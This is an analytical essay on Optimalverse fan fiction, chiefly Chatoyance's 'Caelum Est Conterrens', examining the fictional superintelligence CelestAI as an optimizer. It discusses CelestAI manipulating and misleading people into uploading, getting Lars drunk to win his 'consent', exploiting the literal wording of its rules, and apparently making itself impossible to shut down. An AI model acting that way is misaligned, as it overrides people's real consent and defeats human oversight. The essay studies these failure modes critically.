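# How Chatoyance's Optimalverse fiction portrays CelestAI as an optimizer of human values

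## Chatoyance, Iceman and the story world they share

Chatoyance is the pen name of a writer of fan fiction, amateur stories set in worlds that other people invented. Most of her work starts from *My Little Pony: Friendship Is Magic*, a cartoon series that the toy company Hasbro launched in 2010 for young girls and that soon gained a large following of adults, who call themselves bronies. The cartoon is set in Equestria, a land of talking ponies ruled by Princess Celestia, who raises the sun each morning. Chatoyance's website carries her books under her pen name. According to *The Chatoverse*, a page on the fan-run wiki TV Tropes, she has written more than 800,000 words. The page also reports a post on her forum in which she says that she writes science fiction first and pony stories second.

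That order of priorities fits "Caelum Est Conterrens" ("Heaven Is Terrifying"), her story about a woman deciding whether to let a machine turn her into a pony. It belongs to the Optimalverse, a set of stories by many authors that share the premise of "Friendship is Optimal", by the pseudonymous writer Iceman. In that premise, CelestAI, a superintelligence (an artificial intelligence far more capable than any human), runs Equestria as a virtual world and wants everyone to move in. It appears to people as Princess Celestia. Chatoyance spells its name "Celest A.I."

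### Iceman's original story

Iceman released "Friendship is Optimal" in instalments on FIMFiction, an archive for pony fan fiction, in mid-November 2012. Iceman had edited the draft with help from readers of LessWrong, a rationality forum where Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued for years that a powerful AI with a slightly wrong goal could be a catastrophe. Bukal, one of those readers, thought the story was really great but suggested that Iceman also try it on bronies from outside the forum, to find out which ideas needed more explanation. According to TV Tropes' page *Friendship is Optimal*, Iceman wrote the story partly to draw attention to AI research and its safety.

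The story begins around mid-2011, when Hasbro hires Hofvarpnir Studios to make an online game for its unexpected adult audience. The studio's head, Hanna, is one of the world's leading experts on artificial intelligence. Her studio had to shut down Loki, an AI she made for an earlier game called *The Fall of Asgard*, after it showed signs of wanting to take over the world. For the new game, Equestria Online, she builds CelestAI. According to TV Tropes, Hanna wants an AI that satisfies customers and has no malice toward anyone, and there are hints that she foresees most of what will follow and prefers it to a worse AI taking over. CelestAI later destroys one such AI, which a depressed programmer created by accident and which was about to release a plague to force every human face into something like a smile.

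CelestAI then invents uploading, which records the structure of a person's brain in enough detail for a computer to run their mind. In these stories the recording destroys the brain, and the mind runs on as a pony in Equestria. The characters call this emigration. Many of the first emigrants are terminally ill, but healthy people follow, among them David, a lonely young man with no luck in dating, and Lars, who backed the emigration business for the money. Hanna also emigrates and becomes Celestia's sister, Princess Luna. As people leave, their jobs go undone and life on Earth gets worse for those who stay. Within a few decades, humans are extinct outside the computer. CelestAI begins to turn the Earth into computing hardware, then the other planets, the galaxy and as much of the universe as it can reach.

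Readers have never agreed on whether this is a happy ending. The essay *MLP: Immanetizing The Equestrian* reports that they split about evenly between seeing the story as a utopia and as "a particularly horrifying dystopia". A typical reaction, it says, was that Equestria would be hell but still better than the present world.

### The goal and its limits

Iceman described CelestAI as an optimizer written to "satisfy human values through friendship and ponies". An optimizer compares possible actions and takes the one that scores highest by its goal. The scores come from a utility function, which defines the goal by giving each outcome a number.

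In an early chapter of "Caelum", CelestAI tells the heroine to go to bed, a moment one reader called priceless in a comment on the story. Suppose that CelestAI is choosing between offering her one more quest and sending her to bed, and that its utility function adds up how well each outcome satisfies her values. With invented numbers, the quest might be worth 4 tonight and minus 6 tomorrow, when she is tired at work, for a total of minus 2. Going to bed might be worth minus 1 tonight and 3 tomorrow, for a total of 2, so CelestAI sends her to bed. A fond friend might have done the same, but fondness plays no part in this calculation, and CelestAI would have offered the quest just as readily if it had the higher total. When an action could have several outcomes, a typical optimizer weights each outcome's score by its probability and compares the averages for each action.

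The second half of the goal, "through friendship and ponies", limits how CelestAI can pursue it. Even a person who would be perfectly content as an uploaded human must become a pony to upload. TV Tropes lists as a running joke that CelestAI has to keep amending its own statements to add the phrase.

Hanna also built in limits, the most important of which is consent. CelestAI may not upload people without their consent or force them to give it. It also needs verbal or written consent before it alters someone's mind, as when Lars asks it to make him enjoy being a pony. In some situations it must tell the truth. Its program also contains a definition of "human", which determines whose values count. Late in the story it meets an alien species that most people would never call human, finds that the aliens fit the definition, and absorbs them into Equestria. It uses life that does not fit the definition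 as raw material.

CelestAI's utility function ranks outcomes, while the consent rule excludes certain actions before the ranking starts, however well they would have scored. The plot supports this reading. CelestAI never persuades the last man on Earth to upload, and he dies a human. A machine with the same goal and no such rule would presumably have uploaded him by force years earlier, for his own satisfaction. But CelestAI is bound only by the exact wording of its limits, not their spirit. Its program defines "coercion" and "consent", and CelestAI gets Lars to agree to upload when he is drunk.

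### An open setting

Iceman gave other writers permission to use the setting and started a group for their stories. A text called "The Rules of the Optimalverse" fills in some of the details the original left out. TV Tropes has separate pages for five of the works that followed, of which only "Caelum" is known to be by Chatoyance. It is uncertain whether she wrote any other Optimalverse stories.

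Other authors used CelestAI differently. Defoloce wrote about the period when most people have already gone. According to TV Tropes' page *Friendship Is Optimal: Always Say No*, CelestAI recruits a former American soldier named Greg to reach people who are now willing to upload. *Friendship is Optimal: Veritas Vos Liberabit* (Skyros, 2015), written three years after Iceman's story, follows a man who worries that Hofvarpnir is working on an artificial general intelligence.

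### "Caelum Est Conterrens"

Chatoyance began writing Optimalverse fiction early. The exact date of her first chapter is uncertain, but she probably posted it in the last weeks of 2012, since one of its first readers commented "Wow that was fast" and another looked forward to reading the story over winter break. The story has at least ten chapters, but its total length is uncertain. When a reader pointed out that the Latin participle in the title was in the wrong case, Chatoyance replied that she had known she would get it wrong and asked for advice on the word order before she changed the cover art.

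Some of those first readers had a more serious worry, that Chatoyance would bend CelestAI's character to suit her plot. A commenter who was evidently Iceman replied that the story would still work even if Celestia spoke in a voice Iceman would not have written, because CelestAI would tailor her manner to the person in front of her. Iceman called it an entirely fair criticism of the original that CelestAI talked to everyone in much the same way. For Iceman, it mattered that CelestAI "follows her programming to its logical conclusion". This standard is useful for reading Chatoyance's version because it lets CelestAI's voice and tenderness vary from story to story while her goal and limits stay fixed.

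Her heroine is Síofra Aisling, who is forty-six, lives in Berlin, and hates her job and her coworkers. In the early chapters she starts playing Equestria Online on a PonyPad, the console made for the game. Readers noticed the empty ramen packets piling up on her counters and her poor performance at work, though one could not tell whether the game had caused the mess or whether it was already there. Several were unnerved that the game pronounces her unusual name perfectly the first time she plays. Another reader thought the story filled a gap in Iceman's, which had never quite shown how an ordinary player becomes involved enough to consider emigration.

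*Friendship Is Optimal: Caelum Est Conterrens* centers on its protagonist's decision about whether to upload. The blurb raises the questions of whether she can understand what uploading means and whether she can trust Celestia. By the tenth chapter she has made up her mind, and Chatoyance describes the procedure with some relish. After a flash of heat burns the hair and skin off the dome of the skull, a thick silver cable enters through a hole in the bone. Tiny tubes spread from the cable through the brain, clearing away dead tissue as they go. Each is tipped with wires thinner than a blood cell, which grow along the branches of the nerve cells until they reach a synapse, the junction between one cell and the next, and record it. After ten hours the skull holds a metal sculpture of the brain. The machine then chills the body, which the story calls an "empty", to below 70 kelvins, shatters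 it to powder, recovers the metal and bags the rest as compost, which is said to be the best on the market.

Meanwhile the recorded mind is repaired and wakes in a castle bedroom as Lavender Rhapsody, a pale pony with a red mane. Celestia is at her bedside with Thunder Steed and Limeade, two ponies who are already her friends. Lavender remembers walking past the plastic statue outside the Equestria Experience, the centre where people go to emigrate, and almost nothing after that. That night she asks Celestia whether she is still herself. Celestia asks what her name used to be, and Lavender can answer. She finds that she remembers her whole life except its last few minutes. She concludes that she is the same person, "only now with hooves instead of hands", and feels ashamed of having made a fuss. Her memories don't settle the question the compost raises, because a perfect copy would remember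 the same life and give the same answers.

### The Conversion Bureau

Many of the people who welcomed "Caelum" already knew Chatoyance from the Conversion Bureau, another shared setting that began with someone else's fan fiction. There too, every human must become a pony. A magical Equestria appears in the Pacific and spreads until it replaces an entire exhausted, overcrowded Earth. According to TV Tropes, the expansion takes eight years and there are nineteen billion refugees. Humans cannot survive the change, so they drink a serum that transforms them. *27 Ounces*, one of Chatoyance's stories in the setting, follows the people affected by a single flask of the serum.

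In the Conversion Bureau stories, Celestia is a being of pure magic with purposes of her own, rather than a machine with a goal, and the pressure to change species comes from a deadline that applies to everyone. The badly made AIs that CelestAI destroys are a danger in Iceman's story, but they don't force people to become ponies by a certain date. CelestAI has to make Equestria attractive to people one at a time. The rules about consent also differ. A militant group in the Conversion Bureau stories, the PER, attacks crowds with squirt guns full of serum, which Hanna's limits would forbid CelestAI to do.

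The difference also shows in what people lose. *Taste Of Grass* follows a village of 152 ponies who used to be human and who expect the Earth to end within five or six years. One villager, a gardener named Sweetpepper, gained a fine tenor voice with his new body, and he sings show tunes to his vegetables at night. But his music collection stayed behind in San Francisco, and he will never again hear the music he cannot remember. This loss is his only real regret about becoming a pony. Nothing in the collision of two worlds took account of how much he valued those recordings. An optimizer with his values in its utility function would have had a reason to save them, and in Iceman's story CelestAI keeps a copy of all human art.

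## What CelestAI counts as satisfying a person's values

CelestAI learns a person's values by studying its recording of their mind. What it keeps, discards and repairs there is the best evidence of what it counts as a value. Chatoyance's *Caelum Est* follows this process closely, from the recording of Síofra's brain to her first night as Lavender Rhapsody.

### Rebuilding Síofra's mind

CelestAI begins by discarding most of the recording. It removes what every human has in common, "the ancient and universal operating system of the primate brain", and replaces it with Human.OS, an improved common version that it designed long before, without the original's flaws and evolutionary dead ends. According to the narrator, CelestAI does this because Lavender takes up far less memory if she shares her basic machinery with everyone else.

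CelestAI then repairs what is left, which is whatever makes Síofra different from other people. It fills in the tissue she has lost over the years to tiny strokes and bumps on the head. It also restores the half of her sense of smell that she lost as a child, when she crashed her bicycle down a flight of stairs and hit her head. Then it joins the repaired pattern to Human.OS, connects it to the routines that run her pony body, and starts running her in Equestria.

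This seems to assume that what matters about a person is what sets them apart, which isn't obvious. Nearly everyone cares about many of the same things. CelestAI tells Lavender that having a family is "a fundamental common value". If such values depend on the parts of the brain that people share, then CelestAI has rebuilt their basis in everyone, and whether they survive depends on what it counted as a flaw. Someone designing a better brain might well remove jealousy or shorten grief. Chatoyance gives no example of a flaw that CelestAI corrected in the shared parts, so it is hard to tell how much of Lavender's happiness comes from living in a world that suits her and how much from being changed to suit it.

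CelestAI changes Lavender to suit the world when it gives her a new body. She prods the bed with a hoof and wonders why the hoof feels as if it had always been hers. CelestAI reads the thought and replies that she "would not value" having to learn to walk like a newborn or feeling uncomfortable in her new form, so it dealt with both before waking her. Iceman's emigrants can also walk at once. But according to TV Tropes, David, who becomes a unicorn called Light Sparks, has to learn magic from scratch, almost certainly because he valued starting that way. CelestAI follows the same rule in both cases, removing effort only when the person would rather skip it.

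One of Chatoyance's first readers applied this rule on their own. The reader was surprised that an online game had a pause button, and Chatoyance explained that it makes the player's character untouchable, like a ghost, while the rest of the world carries on. The reader replied that their PonyPad probably wouldn't have the button, because they enjoyed the danger and liked having to find a safe place to stop.

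### Four meanings of "values"

"Values" could mean a person's present wishes, which are what they want given the information they have now. It could also mean their reflective wishes, which are what they would want if they knew more and had thought it through. It could mean the feeling of contentment, or it could mean welfare, which is what is good for them whether or not they want or enjoy it. In ordinary life these overlap so much that the ambiguity causes little trouble, but they diverge when a machine can change both the world and the person.

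CelestAI restores Síofra's sense of smell even though she had stopped wanting it back, which shows that CelestAI doesn't work from present wishes alone. Síofra had stopped wanting it because she had given up hope of healing, and she would surely have wanted it had she known CelestAI could restore it. Her first lunch and dinner as a pony are the most intense experiences of her life, and she is a little disconcerted to learn that food tasted much like this when she was small. The repair also makes her happier and is presumably good for her, so it fits every meaning of satisfying her values except granting her present wishes.

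A harder case comes at bedtime, when CelestAI offers to sing Lavender a lullaby. Part of her is embarrassed and rebels, but she nods, because it was "truly what her heart wanted". She wants both comfort and the dignity of a woman of forty-six, and the narrator treats comfort as her real wish. The stakes are low here, but if CelestAI can treat an objection as superficial whenever it detects a deeper wish, it can treat any objection that way, and the person has no independent way to check whether CelestAI is right.

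CelestAI's best line on the subject comes when Lavender asks whether her foals would be other emigrants in new bodies. CelestAI says they wouldn't, but that some emigrants have chosen to be born again this way because an unhappy childhood had ruined their lives. When Lavender asks why anyone would want that, CelestAI ends its answer with "I do not judge, Lavender, I provide." Chatoyance extends to adults the rescue that Iceman's story gives Rachel, a girl who runs away from an abusive mother and becomes a pegasus filly called Almond Tart.

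Taken literally, the line rules out welfare as a separate standard, since a machine that overrode people's wishes for their own good would be judging them. But CelestAI still has to judge what their wishes are. According to TV Tropes, CelestAI in Iceman's version allows some emigrants to die, but only if they ask and it is convinced that dying would satisfy their values. It therefore has to decide whether a wish to die expresses what the person cares about or only temporary unhappiness. So the line makes most sense as a claim that CelestAI doesn't judge whether a value is a good one to have.

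Lavender makes the same distinction that night. She finds it odd that CelestAI's constant mind-reading doesn't feel threatening, and tells herself that it could only do "good things. Or at least satisfying things." Her correction concedes a lot, because whether something is good might depend on other people or on standards she has never considered, while whether it satisfies her depends only on her. CelestAI has also just rebuilt her mind, so her lack of alarm is weak evidence that there is nothing to fear.

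Most of the evidence suggests that CelestAI doesn't equate satisfying a person's values with giving them pleasure. It can edit minds, so if contentment were its whole goal, it could make everyone blissful. Instead, it gives Lavender a day with friends and leaves her some doubts. When she can't remember whether she was brave at the moment of emigration, it tells her that her heart was beating fast, but she spoke clearly and didn't clutch the arms of the chair. She tries to believe this and finds that she will need more time and evidence, though CelestAI could presumably have installed the belief. In Iceman's story, too, emigrants can still feel some pain and can suffer mentally. David, whose satisfactions earn him points called bits, notices that an epiphany earns four times as many as a particularly good round of sex, and wonders whether it will make him four times happier. CelestAI supplies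 as much contentment as each of these characters values. For Lars, who spends most of his time drunk or having sex under his pony name Hoppy Times, pleasure and satisfaction are nearly the same.

Hanna is harder to fit in. TV Tropes' *Fridge / Friendship is Optimal*, a list of implications that strike readers only later, points out that by the end one of her biggest values is not having screwed up royally, and adds that this is nothing CelestAI can't handle. But that value is about the past, and CelestAI can't go back and make her design choices turn out well. It could persuade her that they did, or make her care less. If either counts as satisfying the value, then satisfaction depends on Hanna's state of mind rather than on what happened, and contentment is enough after all. Someone who values the truth wouldn't accept that on reflection. What CelestAI does for Hanna is left to the imagination.

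On the whole, CelestAI seems to pursue something close to people's reflective wishes, as it estimates them. The weakness of that standard is that CelestAI also shapes the reflection. Iceman's Lars has a terrible first month as a pony, then learns that CelestAI could have changed his brain so that he enjoyed it. He admits that he would have refused the offer at the start, and demands to know why CelestAI didn't arrange things so that he would come to want the change. CelestAI stares at him until he realises that it has. His wish is sincere by then, but CelestAI planned the month of misery that produced it. In Chatoyance's version, CelestAI spares Lavender this by making the adjustment before she wakes. This is kinder, but it also removes the period in which a person can notice that they don't yet like what they have become.

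### Friends made to order

The pony part of "through friendship and ponies" mostly requires compromise. In Iceman's Equestria ponies are vegetarian, for instance, so CelestAI grows plants that taste like meat for those who miss it. CelestAI also changes people so that they find ponies attractive. Chatoyance shows this change in a single moment, when Lavender smells Thunder Steed's musky scent and her heart beats faster "though she knew not why".

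Friendship needs other minds, and CelestAI makes most of them. In Chatoyance's stories, some shards form around one emigrant who has no interest in other people from the human world. Many more hold families or groups of friends who value being together, and a few are whole cities of emigrants. The most common kind mixes emigrants with created ponies.

The narrator's figures for how many minds CelestAI holds don't agree. The narrator first says that she holds more than a hundred billion, of which some are emigrants and far more are created minds "equal in every respect". A paragraph later, more than a hundred million "human level minds" live in over three million shards. If the created ponies are the equals of humans, the second count should include them too, and one of the numbers is wrong by a factor of about a thousand. Chatoyance may have meant the smaller number to cover only emigrants,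 which would average roughly 33 emigrants per shard and a thousand created minds per emigrant. The text doesn't directly support this reading.

Thunder Steed and Limeade, who greet Lavender when she wakes, show what such a mind is like from the outside. Thunder throws his forelegs around her and says his world is now complete. Limeade has to explain that he is in love with her, and by evening he and Lavender have kissed. Limeade works as a maid in the castle and weeps with joy at her friend's arrival, but she also has a witty boyfriend, a film actor named Rhubarb Grommish, so her life doesn't revolve entirely around Lavender.

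According to the narrator, CelestAI creates these ponies to fulfil the values of others, and "in return" they have their own values fulfilled. This differs from a bargain between two parties who each arrive with their own wishes, because CelestAI had to discover Lavender's wishes and work around them but could choose Thunder's. Suppose Lavender would like a suitor, and a stallion with randomly chosen tastes would have a one in ten chance of falling for her. CelestAI could introduce her to ten such stallions and disappoint nine of them, or it could make one who already adores her. The second plan is obviously better for an optimizer, since it satisfies both ponies completely. Thunder's values are therefore satisfied, but CelestAI probably picked them because it could satisfy them.

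Humans don't choose their first values either. They get them from evolution and upbringing, neither of which reliably makes them happy, and CelestAI can't create a mind that has no values at all. Thunder may well be better off than most humans in love. But if CelestAI designed him to be devoted, his devotion isn't evidence that the relationship is good for him. When a human friend stays for years, that is some evidence that the friendship is good for them, because they could have found it wasn't and left. Lavender does at least care about Thunder in turn. She worries that she has hurt his back by lying across it, though that isn't why he asks to stay behind in the bedroom.

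Iceman's David has a stranger version of the same friendship. While he is still human, he stands up for Butterscotch, a shy unicorn in the game whom another pony is bullying, and a romance follows. She is then only a character that CelestAI controls. After David emigrates, CelestAI gives her her own neural network, which makes her a real person, and lets her keep most of her history but not the constant bullying. This is kind to Butterscotch, but it also means that nobody experienced the suffering that first drew David to her.

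According to TV Tropes, Iceman has said that CelestAI gives created ponies the same value as humans, but this protects them less than one might hope. The site's *Fridge* page describes a case that Iceman raised himself, in which CelestAI satisfies a rapist or a serial killer by designing ponies to be perfect victims, some of whom enjoy it. Equal value gives CelestAI a reason to make victims who don't mind, without requiring it to judge the killer. A reader on the forum for the Eldraeverse, another science-fiction setting, objected that CelestAI makes minds as instruments for satisfying other minds without first checking whether the values it satisfies are sane or ethical. The same reader granted that humanity had still been absurdly lucky, given the other AIs that people were trying to build. In Chatoyance's tenth chapter, nobody uses a created pony cruelly, and CelestAI promises that Lavender's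 foals will be "full and complete new beings", but nothing in the rule CelestAI describes would prevent such cruelty in somebody else's shard.

### Whether CelestAI loves the minds it keeps

Chatoyance's narrator says that CelestAI loves all these minds, if love means looking after the needs and safety of others whom one considers more important than oneself. The claim depends on this definition, under which love consists of what one does and whom one puts first. CelestAI meets it easily, because it looks after its ponies tirelessly and has no purpose apart from them.

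Most people would want love to include more than that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on friendship describes a distinctive concern for one's friend that might reasonably count as love. It also distinguishes agape, a love that is thought to create worth in its object rather than respond to worth already there. CelestAI's concern looks a little like agape. It values Lavender because she fits a definition in its program, not for her wit or courage. It would treat any creature that didn't fit, however lovable, as raw material.

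Iceman's CelestAI, when pressed, insists that its friendship is purposeful but no less real. While someone is still deciding whether to emigrate, a reader can't tell whether CelestAI is kind only because it needs their cooperation. Chatoyance's bedroom scene is useful evidence because CelestAI still straightens Lavender's covers after she has emigrated, so its kindness was evidently more than a way to recruit her. But satisfying Lavender was the purpose of recruiting her, so an optimizer with this goal would behave the same way whether or not it felt anything. The narrator's claim therefore gives a reader no new way to predict what CelestAI will do.

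The claim affects how readers feel about the machine. TV Tropes notes that some readers of Iceman's story had to be told it was meant as cosmic horror rather than wish-fulfilment. Chatoyance makes that mistake even easier by putting the compost and the lullaby in one chapter and ending with the lullaby. One of her early readers called the story "So manipulative and not", and was frightened without knowing why. Lavender herself has a moment of doubt when CelestAI sees her frown and asks whether something is troubling her. She knows that it monitors her every thought and could tell her what she is feeling to nine decimal places, so she wonders whether it asks because being asked satisfies her values.

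## How CelestAI persuades people to upload, and whether they consent

When CelestAI asks Lavender what is troubling her, she has already emigrated, and it needs nothing more from her. Before that, it needed her permission and could keep talking to her until she gave it. How much that permission counts as consent depends a good deal on how CelestAI obtained it.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

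Persuading someone, in the strict sense, means giving them reasons they can weigh for themselves. Deceiving them means deliberately making them believe something false, whether by lying, by saying true things that mislead, or by keeping quiet at the right moment. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, but most accounts describe influence that bypasses a person's judgement, for instance through loneliness, flattery or drink. It needn't involve any falsehood. A rough test is whether the influence would still work after being explained. A good reason to buy a house is still a good reason after the estate agent admits to wanting the commission, but flattery tends to stop working once the flatterer explains its purpose.

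CelestAI's pitch to David, the lonely young man in Iceman's story, mixes all of these. According to TV Tropes, it tells him that in college dating the top 70% of attractive women chase the top 30% of "alpha bad boys", and that people have lied to him all his life about girls wanting someone nice. The story leaves open whether this is true. If it isn't, CelestAI has deceived him, and even if it is, CelestAI has targeted his most painful insecurity with a claim that has little bearing on whether he should let a machine destroy his brain. But the pitch also contains a real reason to upload, because David's shard turns out to have about twenty mares for every stallion, which is what CelestAI led him to hope for.

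An optimizer compares these methods by their chance of working and their drawbacks, and has no reason to sort them as a scrupulous person would. According to TV Tropes, CelestAI rarely lies outright because being seen as untrustworthy would hurt it later, so it relies on omissions and exact wording instead. That is a fairly good reason not to lie, but it wouldn't apply to a lie that nobody could ever discover.

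Different approaches also work on different people. Bukal, commenting on Iceman's draft, liked that people leave a conversation with CelestAI in whatever state of mind it wanted. He thought Iceman could go further and have it tailor what it says to each human, perhaps even contradicting itself. Iceman later conceded the point about tailoring in a comment on Chatoyance's early chapters. The archive omits user names, but only the original story's author could take the blame, as this commenter does, for not varying CelestAI's speech from one character to the next, "when of course she would".

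Bukal's suggestion about contradictions is harder to apply to "Caelum" than to Iceman's story. Iceman's story has several main characters, so readers can compare what CelestAI says to each, but "Caelum" follows one heroine, Síofra, and readers mostly hear what she hears.

### Síofra's path to the chair

CelestAI begins persuading people with a toy that seems to require very little of them. One of Chatoyance's first readers quoted the phrase "No in-app purchases at all" and commented only "Ha!" The game then correctly pronounces the name of Síofra, a woman in Berlin. The name is Irish, pronounced roughly "SHEE-fra", and she presumably hears it mispronounced most days.

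The commenters argued over whether this was sinister. One found it unnerving that the game says the name aloud with no hint of how it could know it. Another replied that people who start a new game willingly accept whatever happens, because they want to be entertained, and half expect to be addressed directly. The second commenter probably meant this as reassurance, but it also explains why a game is a good place to start persuading someone. Síofra would expect an explanation from a stranger in the street who knew her name, but in a game she has already agreed to play along. Hearing her name said correctly gives her no reason to do anything, though it may well make her like whoever said it.

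CelestAI then tells Síofra to go to bed. The advice is sound, and she can check the reason for it by looking at a clock. It also helps CelestAI earn her trust, because an ordinary games company would want her to keep playing, and customers usually trust a seller who talks them out of a purchase. Síofra will later need to trust CelestAI about something she can't check. The early reader's verdict, "So manipulative and not", seems about right for this moment. If CelestAI added that it was hoping to scan her brain, the advice would still be sound, but she might trust CelestAI less.

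Many readers knew from Iceman's story where the game leads, but this did little to put them off. One wrote of the PonyPad, "I don't even know what chaos will ensue, but I want one."

At some point the game gives Lavender friends. When she wakes in Chatoyance's tenth chapter, she recognises Thunder Steed at once and knows that the green pony in a maid's uniform "could only be Limeade". Thunder is grateful to "finally" have her there. So while she was deciding whether to upload, she knew two ponies who wanted her to come, and refusing would have disappointed them.

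The tenth chapter leaves open a more troubling question, which is whether those ponies had minds of their own at that time. In Iceman's story, CelestAI controls all the game's characters, including Butterscotch, and many players don't realise it. If Chatoyance's companions began in the same way, the friends who missed Síofra were CelestAI using other voices, and her belief that somebody else was waiting for her was false when it mattered. If they already had minds of their own, they may have missed her sincerely, even though CelestAI had created them.

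Síofra also tried Equestria before uploading. Lavender finds the Celestia at her bedside more splendid than the one she saw through the virtual reality system at the Equestria Experience. A trial visit is among the most honest sales methods, and on this evidence CelestAI undersold Equestria. But she could learn from the trial only what Equestria is like for a living visitor, not whether she would survive the upload.

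We don't know how CelestAI argued for emigration in the talks that followed, but the tenth chapter contains some traces of them. CelestAI says Lavender had a tough time deciding. Lavender reassures herself that she isn't a copy, a soulless robot, a "P-Zombie" (a being that acts exactly like a person but experiences nothing) or a "Chinese Room" (the philosopher John Searle's imagined room in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding a word). She has this list ready when she wakes up, so she had probably been worrying about it beforehand. One early commenter guessed from the cover picture that she would come to regret her decision, but she doesn't regret it on her first day.

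### The request that she can't remember

The last stage is a spoken request, which Lavender can't remember. She remembers little after passing the plastic statue of the cartoon pony Pinkie Pie, except, faintly, "something about having no money". She can't say whether money played any part in her decision. CelestAI says her brain had no time to store her final minutes as lasting memories. This is plausible, since people who are knocked unconscious often forget the moments before the blow. CelestAI adds that it wasn't yet connected to her mind, so it can't tell her what she was thinking.

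She asks whether she said anything. CelestAI answers, "No, you did not", and says she was very quiet. A moment later it tells her that she stated her wish to emigrate "in a clear and firm voice", which, taken literally, contradicts its first answer.

CelestAI is probably not lying when she says Lavender was silent, because she goes on to mention that Lavender spoke, and Lavender doesn't seem misled. CelestAI most likely means that Lavender said nothing apart from the formal request, though the wording may also be a slip by Chatoyance. Whether the rest of the account is accurate is uncertain, because the chapter opens after the recording has finished.

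The consent rule exists to protect her from CelestAI, but she has only CelestAI's account of whether it followed the rule. CelestAI aims to satisfy her values, so unless she valued the truth more than comfort, it would have had some reason to tell her the same flattering story even if she had sobbed and gripped the chair.

### How a consent rule turns a "yes" into a target

Hanna presumably required consent because a "yes" normally shows that someone wants what they are agreeing to. It shows this because the person asking has limited control over the answer, but CelestAI has a great deal. TV Tropes' *YMMV / Friendship is Optimal*, a page of readers' reactions, suggests that CelestAI could arrange events to make almost anyone agree to upload, however reluctant they would otherwise be.

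As an invented example, suppose CelestAI approaches a hundred people. It estimates that each person who emigrates is worth 100 points of satisfied values and each who stays human is worth 10. It can give them a plain explanation of what uploading involves, which 40% will accept, or a pitch tailored to each person, which 95% will accept.

| Method | Emigrate | Stay human | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
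| Plain explanation | 40 | 60 | 4,600 |
| Tailored pitch | 95 | 5 | 9,550 |
| Force, which the rule forbids | 100 | 0 | 10,000 |

CelestAI chooses the tailored pitch, which scores more than twice as much as the plain explanation and breaks no rule. The ban on force lowers its score by only 450 points and keeps five people out of Equestria. If everyone who would accept the plain explanation also accepts the pitch, then the pitch also wins over 55 of the 60 people (about 92%) who would have turned down the plain explanation. Someone who hears a "yes" can therefore no longer tell much about whether the speaker would have wanted to go after a plain explanation.

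CelestAI has not necessarily manipulated those 55 people. A good doctor also explains an operation differently to a frightened patient than to a curious one, and some of the 55 might have refused the plain explanation because they panicked or misunderstood it. If the tailoring helped them understand, their consent is better than their refusal would have been. But CelestAI scores 9,550 whether its pitch clears up people's confusions or exploits them, so maximizing the score doesn't favor a pitch that clears them up.

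Stricter consent rules would help somewhat, but they wouldn't give CelestAI any reason to care whether people really want to upload. TV Tropes points out that the consent CelestAI needs doesn't have to be informed, and that the right words count even if the speaker barely understands them. The Eldraeverse reader who thought humanity had been lucky also remarked that the superintelligence in that setting would offer friendship and ponies too, but with "rather tighter consent rules". Requiring people to be sober, or to be able to explain the procedure in their own words, would rule out some of the worst methods. CelestAI would then search the remaining methods for the one that best produced sober, well-explained agreement.

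### Lars and the beer

Iceman's Lars shows how little the rule can require. CelestAI gets his help with the emigration business by letting him take all the credit for the idea. As other people leave for Equestria, the fortune he made from it buys less and less. He complains that the money he makes from their emigration is pointless if he can't spend it on making himself happy.

According to TV Tropes, CelestAI forces him to come to an Equestria Experience centre to talk. It calls him by his pony name, Hoppy Times, which infuriates him, and gives him a virtual beer. He is drunk after one, and the story hints that CelestAI has put a large amount of alcohol directly into his bloodstream. When he protests that arranging events to push him into uploading amounts to coercion, it explains that its programmed definition of coercion doesn't cover this.

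By most legal and ethical standards, Lars doesn't consent. The case that Síofra consents is much stronger. So far as the tenth chapter shows, she was sober, took her time and walked to the centre herself. CelestAI coaxes her with attention and company, whereas it corners Lars. It takes care to pronounce her name properly, but calls him by a name he hates. Yet each approach suits its target, and the same calculation could have produced both. CelestAI may have been gentle with Síofra only because gentleness worked on her. The rule would not have stopped it from using beer on her too if she had been as stubborn as Lars.

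Everyone who hasn't left yet faces the same pressure as Lars. Life on Earth gets worse with each departure, so staying becomes less attractive without any threat from CelestAI. The people who remain can't do much about it. Bukal expected some readers to wonder why Lars never tries to shut CelestAI down, and assumed that it had made itself invincible before doing anything likely to antagonise people.

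### "Am I really still me?"

Even someone sober and unhurried can consent to emigration only if they understand what will happen to them, and the largest uncertainty is whether they will survive it. When Lavender raises this on her first night, CelestAI never tells her that she is the same person. It asks for her old name, then says "You remember your own life do you?" in a tone that sounds to her like mockery. She indignantly insists that she does. CelestAI replies that she has answered her own question "all by yourself", although it chose every step that led her to the answer. People tend to hold a conclusion more firmly when they think they reached it unaided.

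Her reasoning, written out, goes like this:

1. Lavender remembers Síofra's life, except for its last few minutes.
2. By any feeling she can consult, she is the woman who walked the streets of Berlin.
3. Anyone who remembers a life as her own, and feels that she is the person who lived it, is that person.
4. So Lavender is Síofra.

Neither of them states the third step, but the conclusion depends on it, and it has respectable support. John Locke argued in the 1690s that a person extends as far back as their consciousness of past actions does. He thought that if a prince's mind woke up in a cobbler's body, that person would be the prince and would be accountable for what the prince had done. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), held that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains of memory, intention and character, whatever causes them. On that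 view, turning the old brain to compost is no worse than the slow replacement of matter in every living body.

Chatoyance gives Lavender some of Síofra's personality as well as her memories. Lavender still can't think of herself as brave and still bristles when she suspects that someone is talking down to her, so someone who had known Síofra would probably recognise her.

One old difficulty is that CelestAI could run the recording twice. Both ponies would remember Berlin and feel like Síofra, but they would be two people, so they couldn't both be the one woman who sat in the chair. Parfit accepted this and concluded that identity matters less than people think. The Eldraeverse reader is similarly cautious, calling the emigrants "minds recognizably descended from their previous iterations".

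Lavender's evidence that she is Síofra comes from the system that wanted her to upload, which is a difficulty more particular to this story. CelestAI recorded her memories, repaired them and decided what to restore. It also made a hoof she had owned for a few minutes feel as if it had always been hers. If CelestAI can create a false feeling of continuity for a hoof, it could do so for a whole self, so neither her memories nor her feeling of being Síofra can settle whether she is.

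The objection takes away the support that Lavender thought she had, but it doesn't prove that Síofra is dead, since everyone relies on memories they can't fully check. Even if Síofra valued surviving, CelestAI's aim of satisfying her values doesn't guarantee that she did, because CelestAI goes by the definitions in its program. If those count Lavender as the same human, CelestAI gets the same score whether or not Síofra has survived in any sense that she would have cared about.

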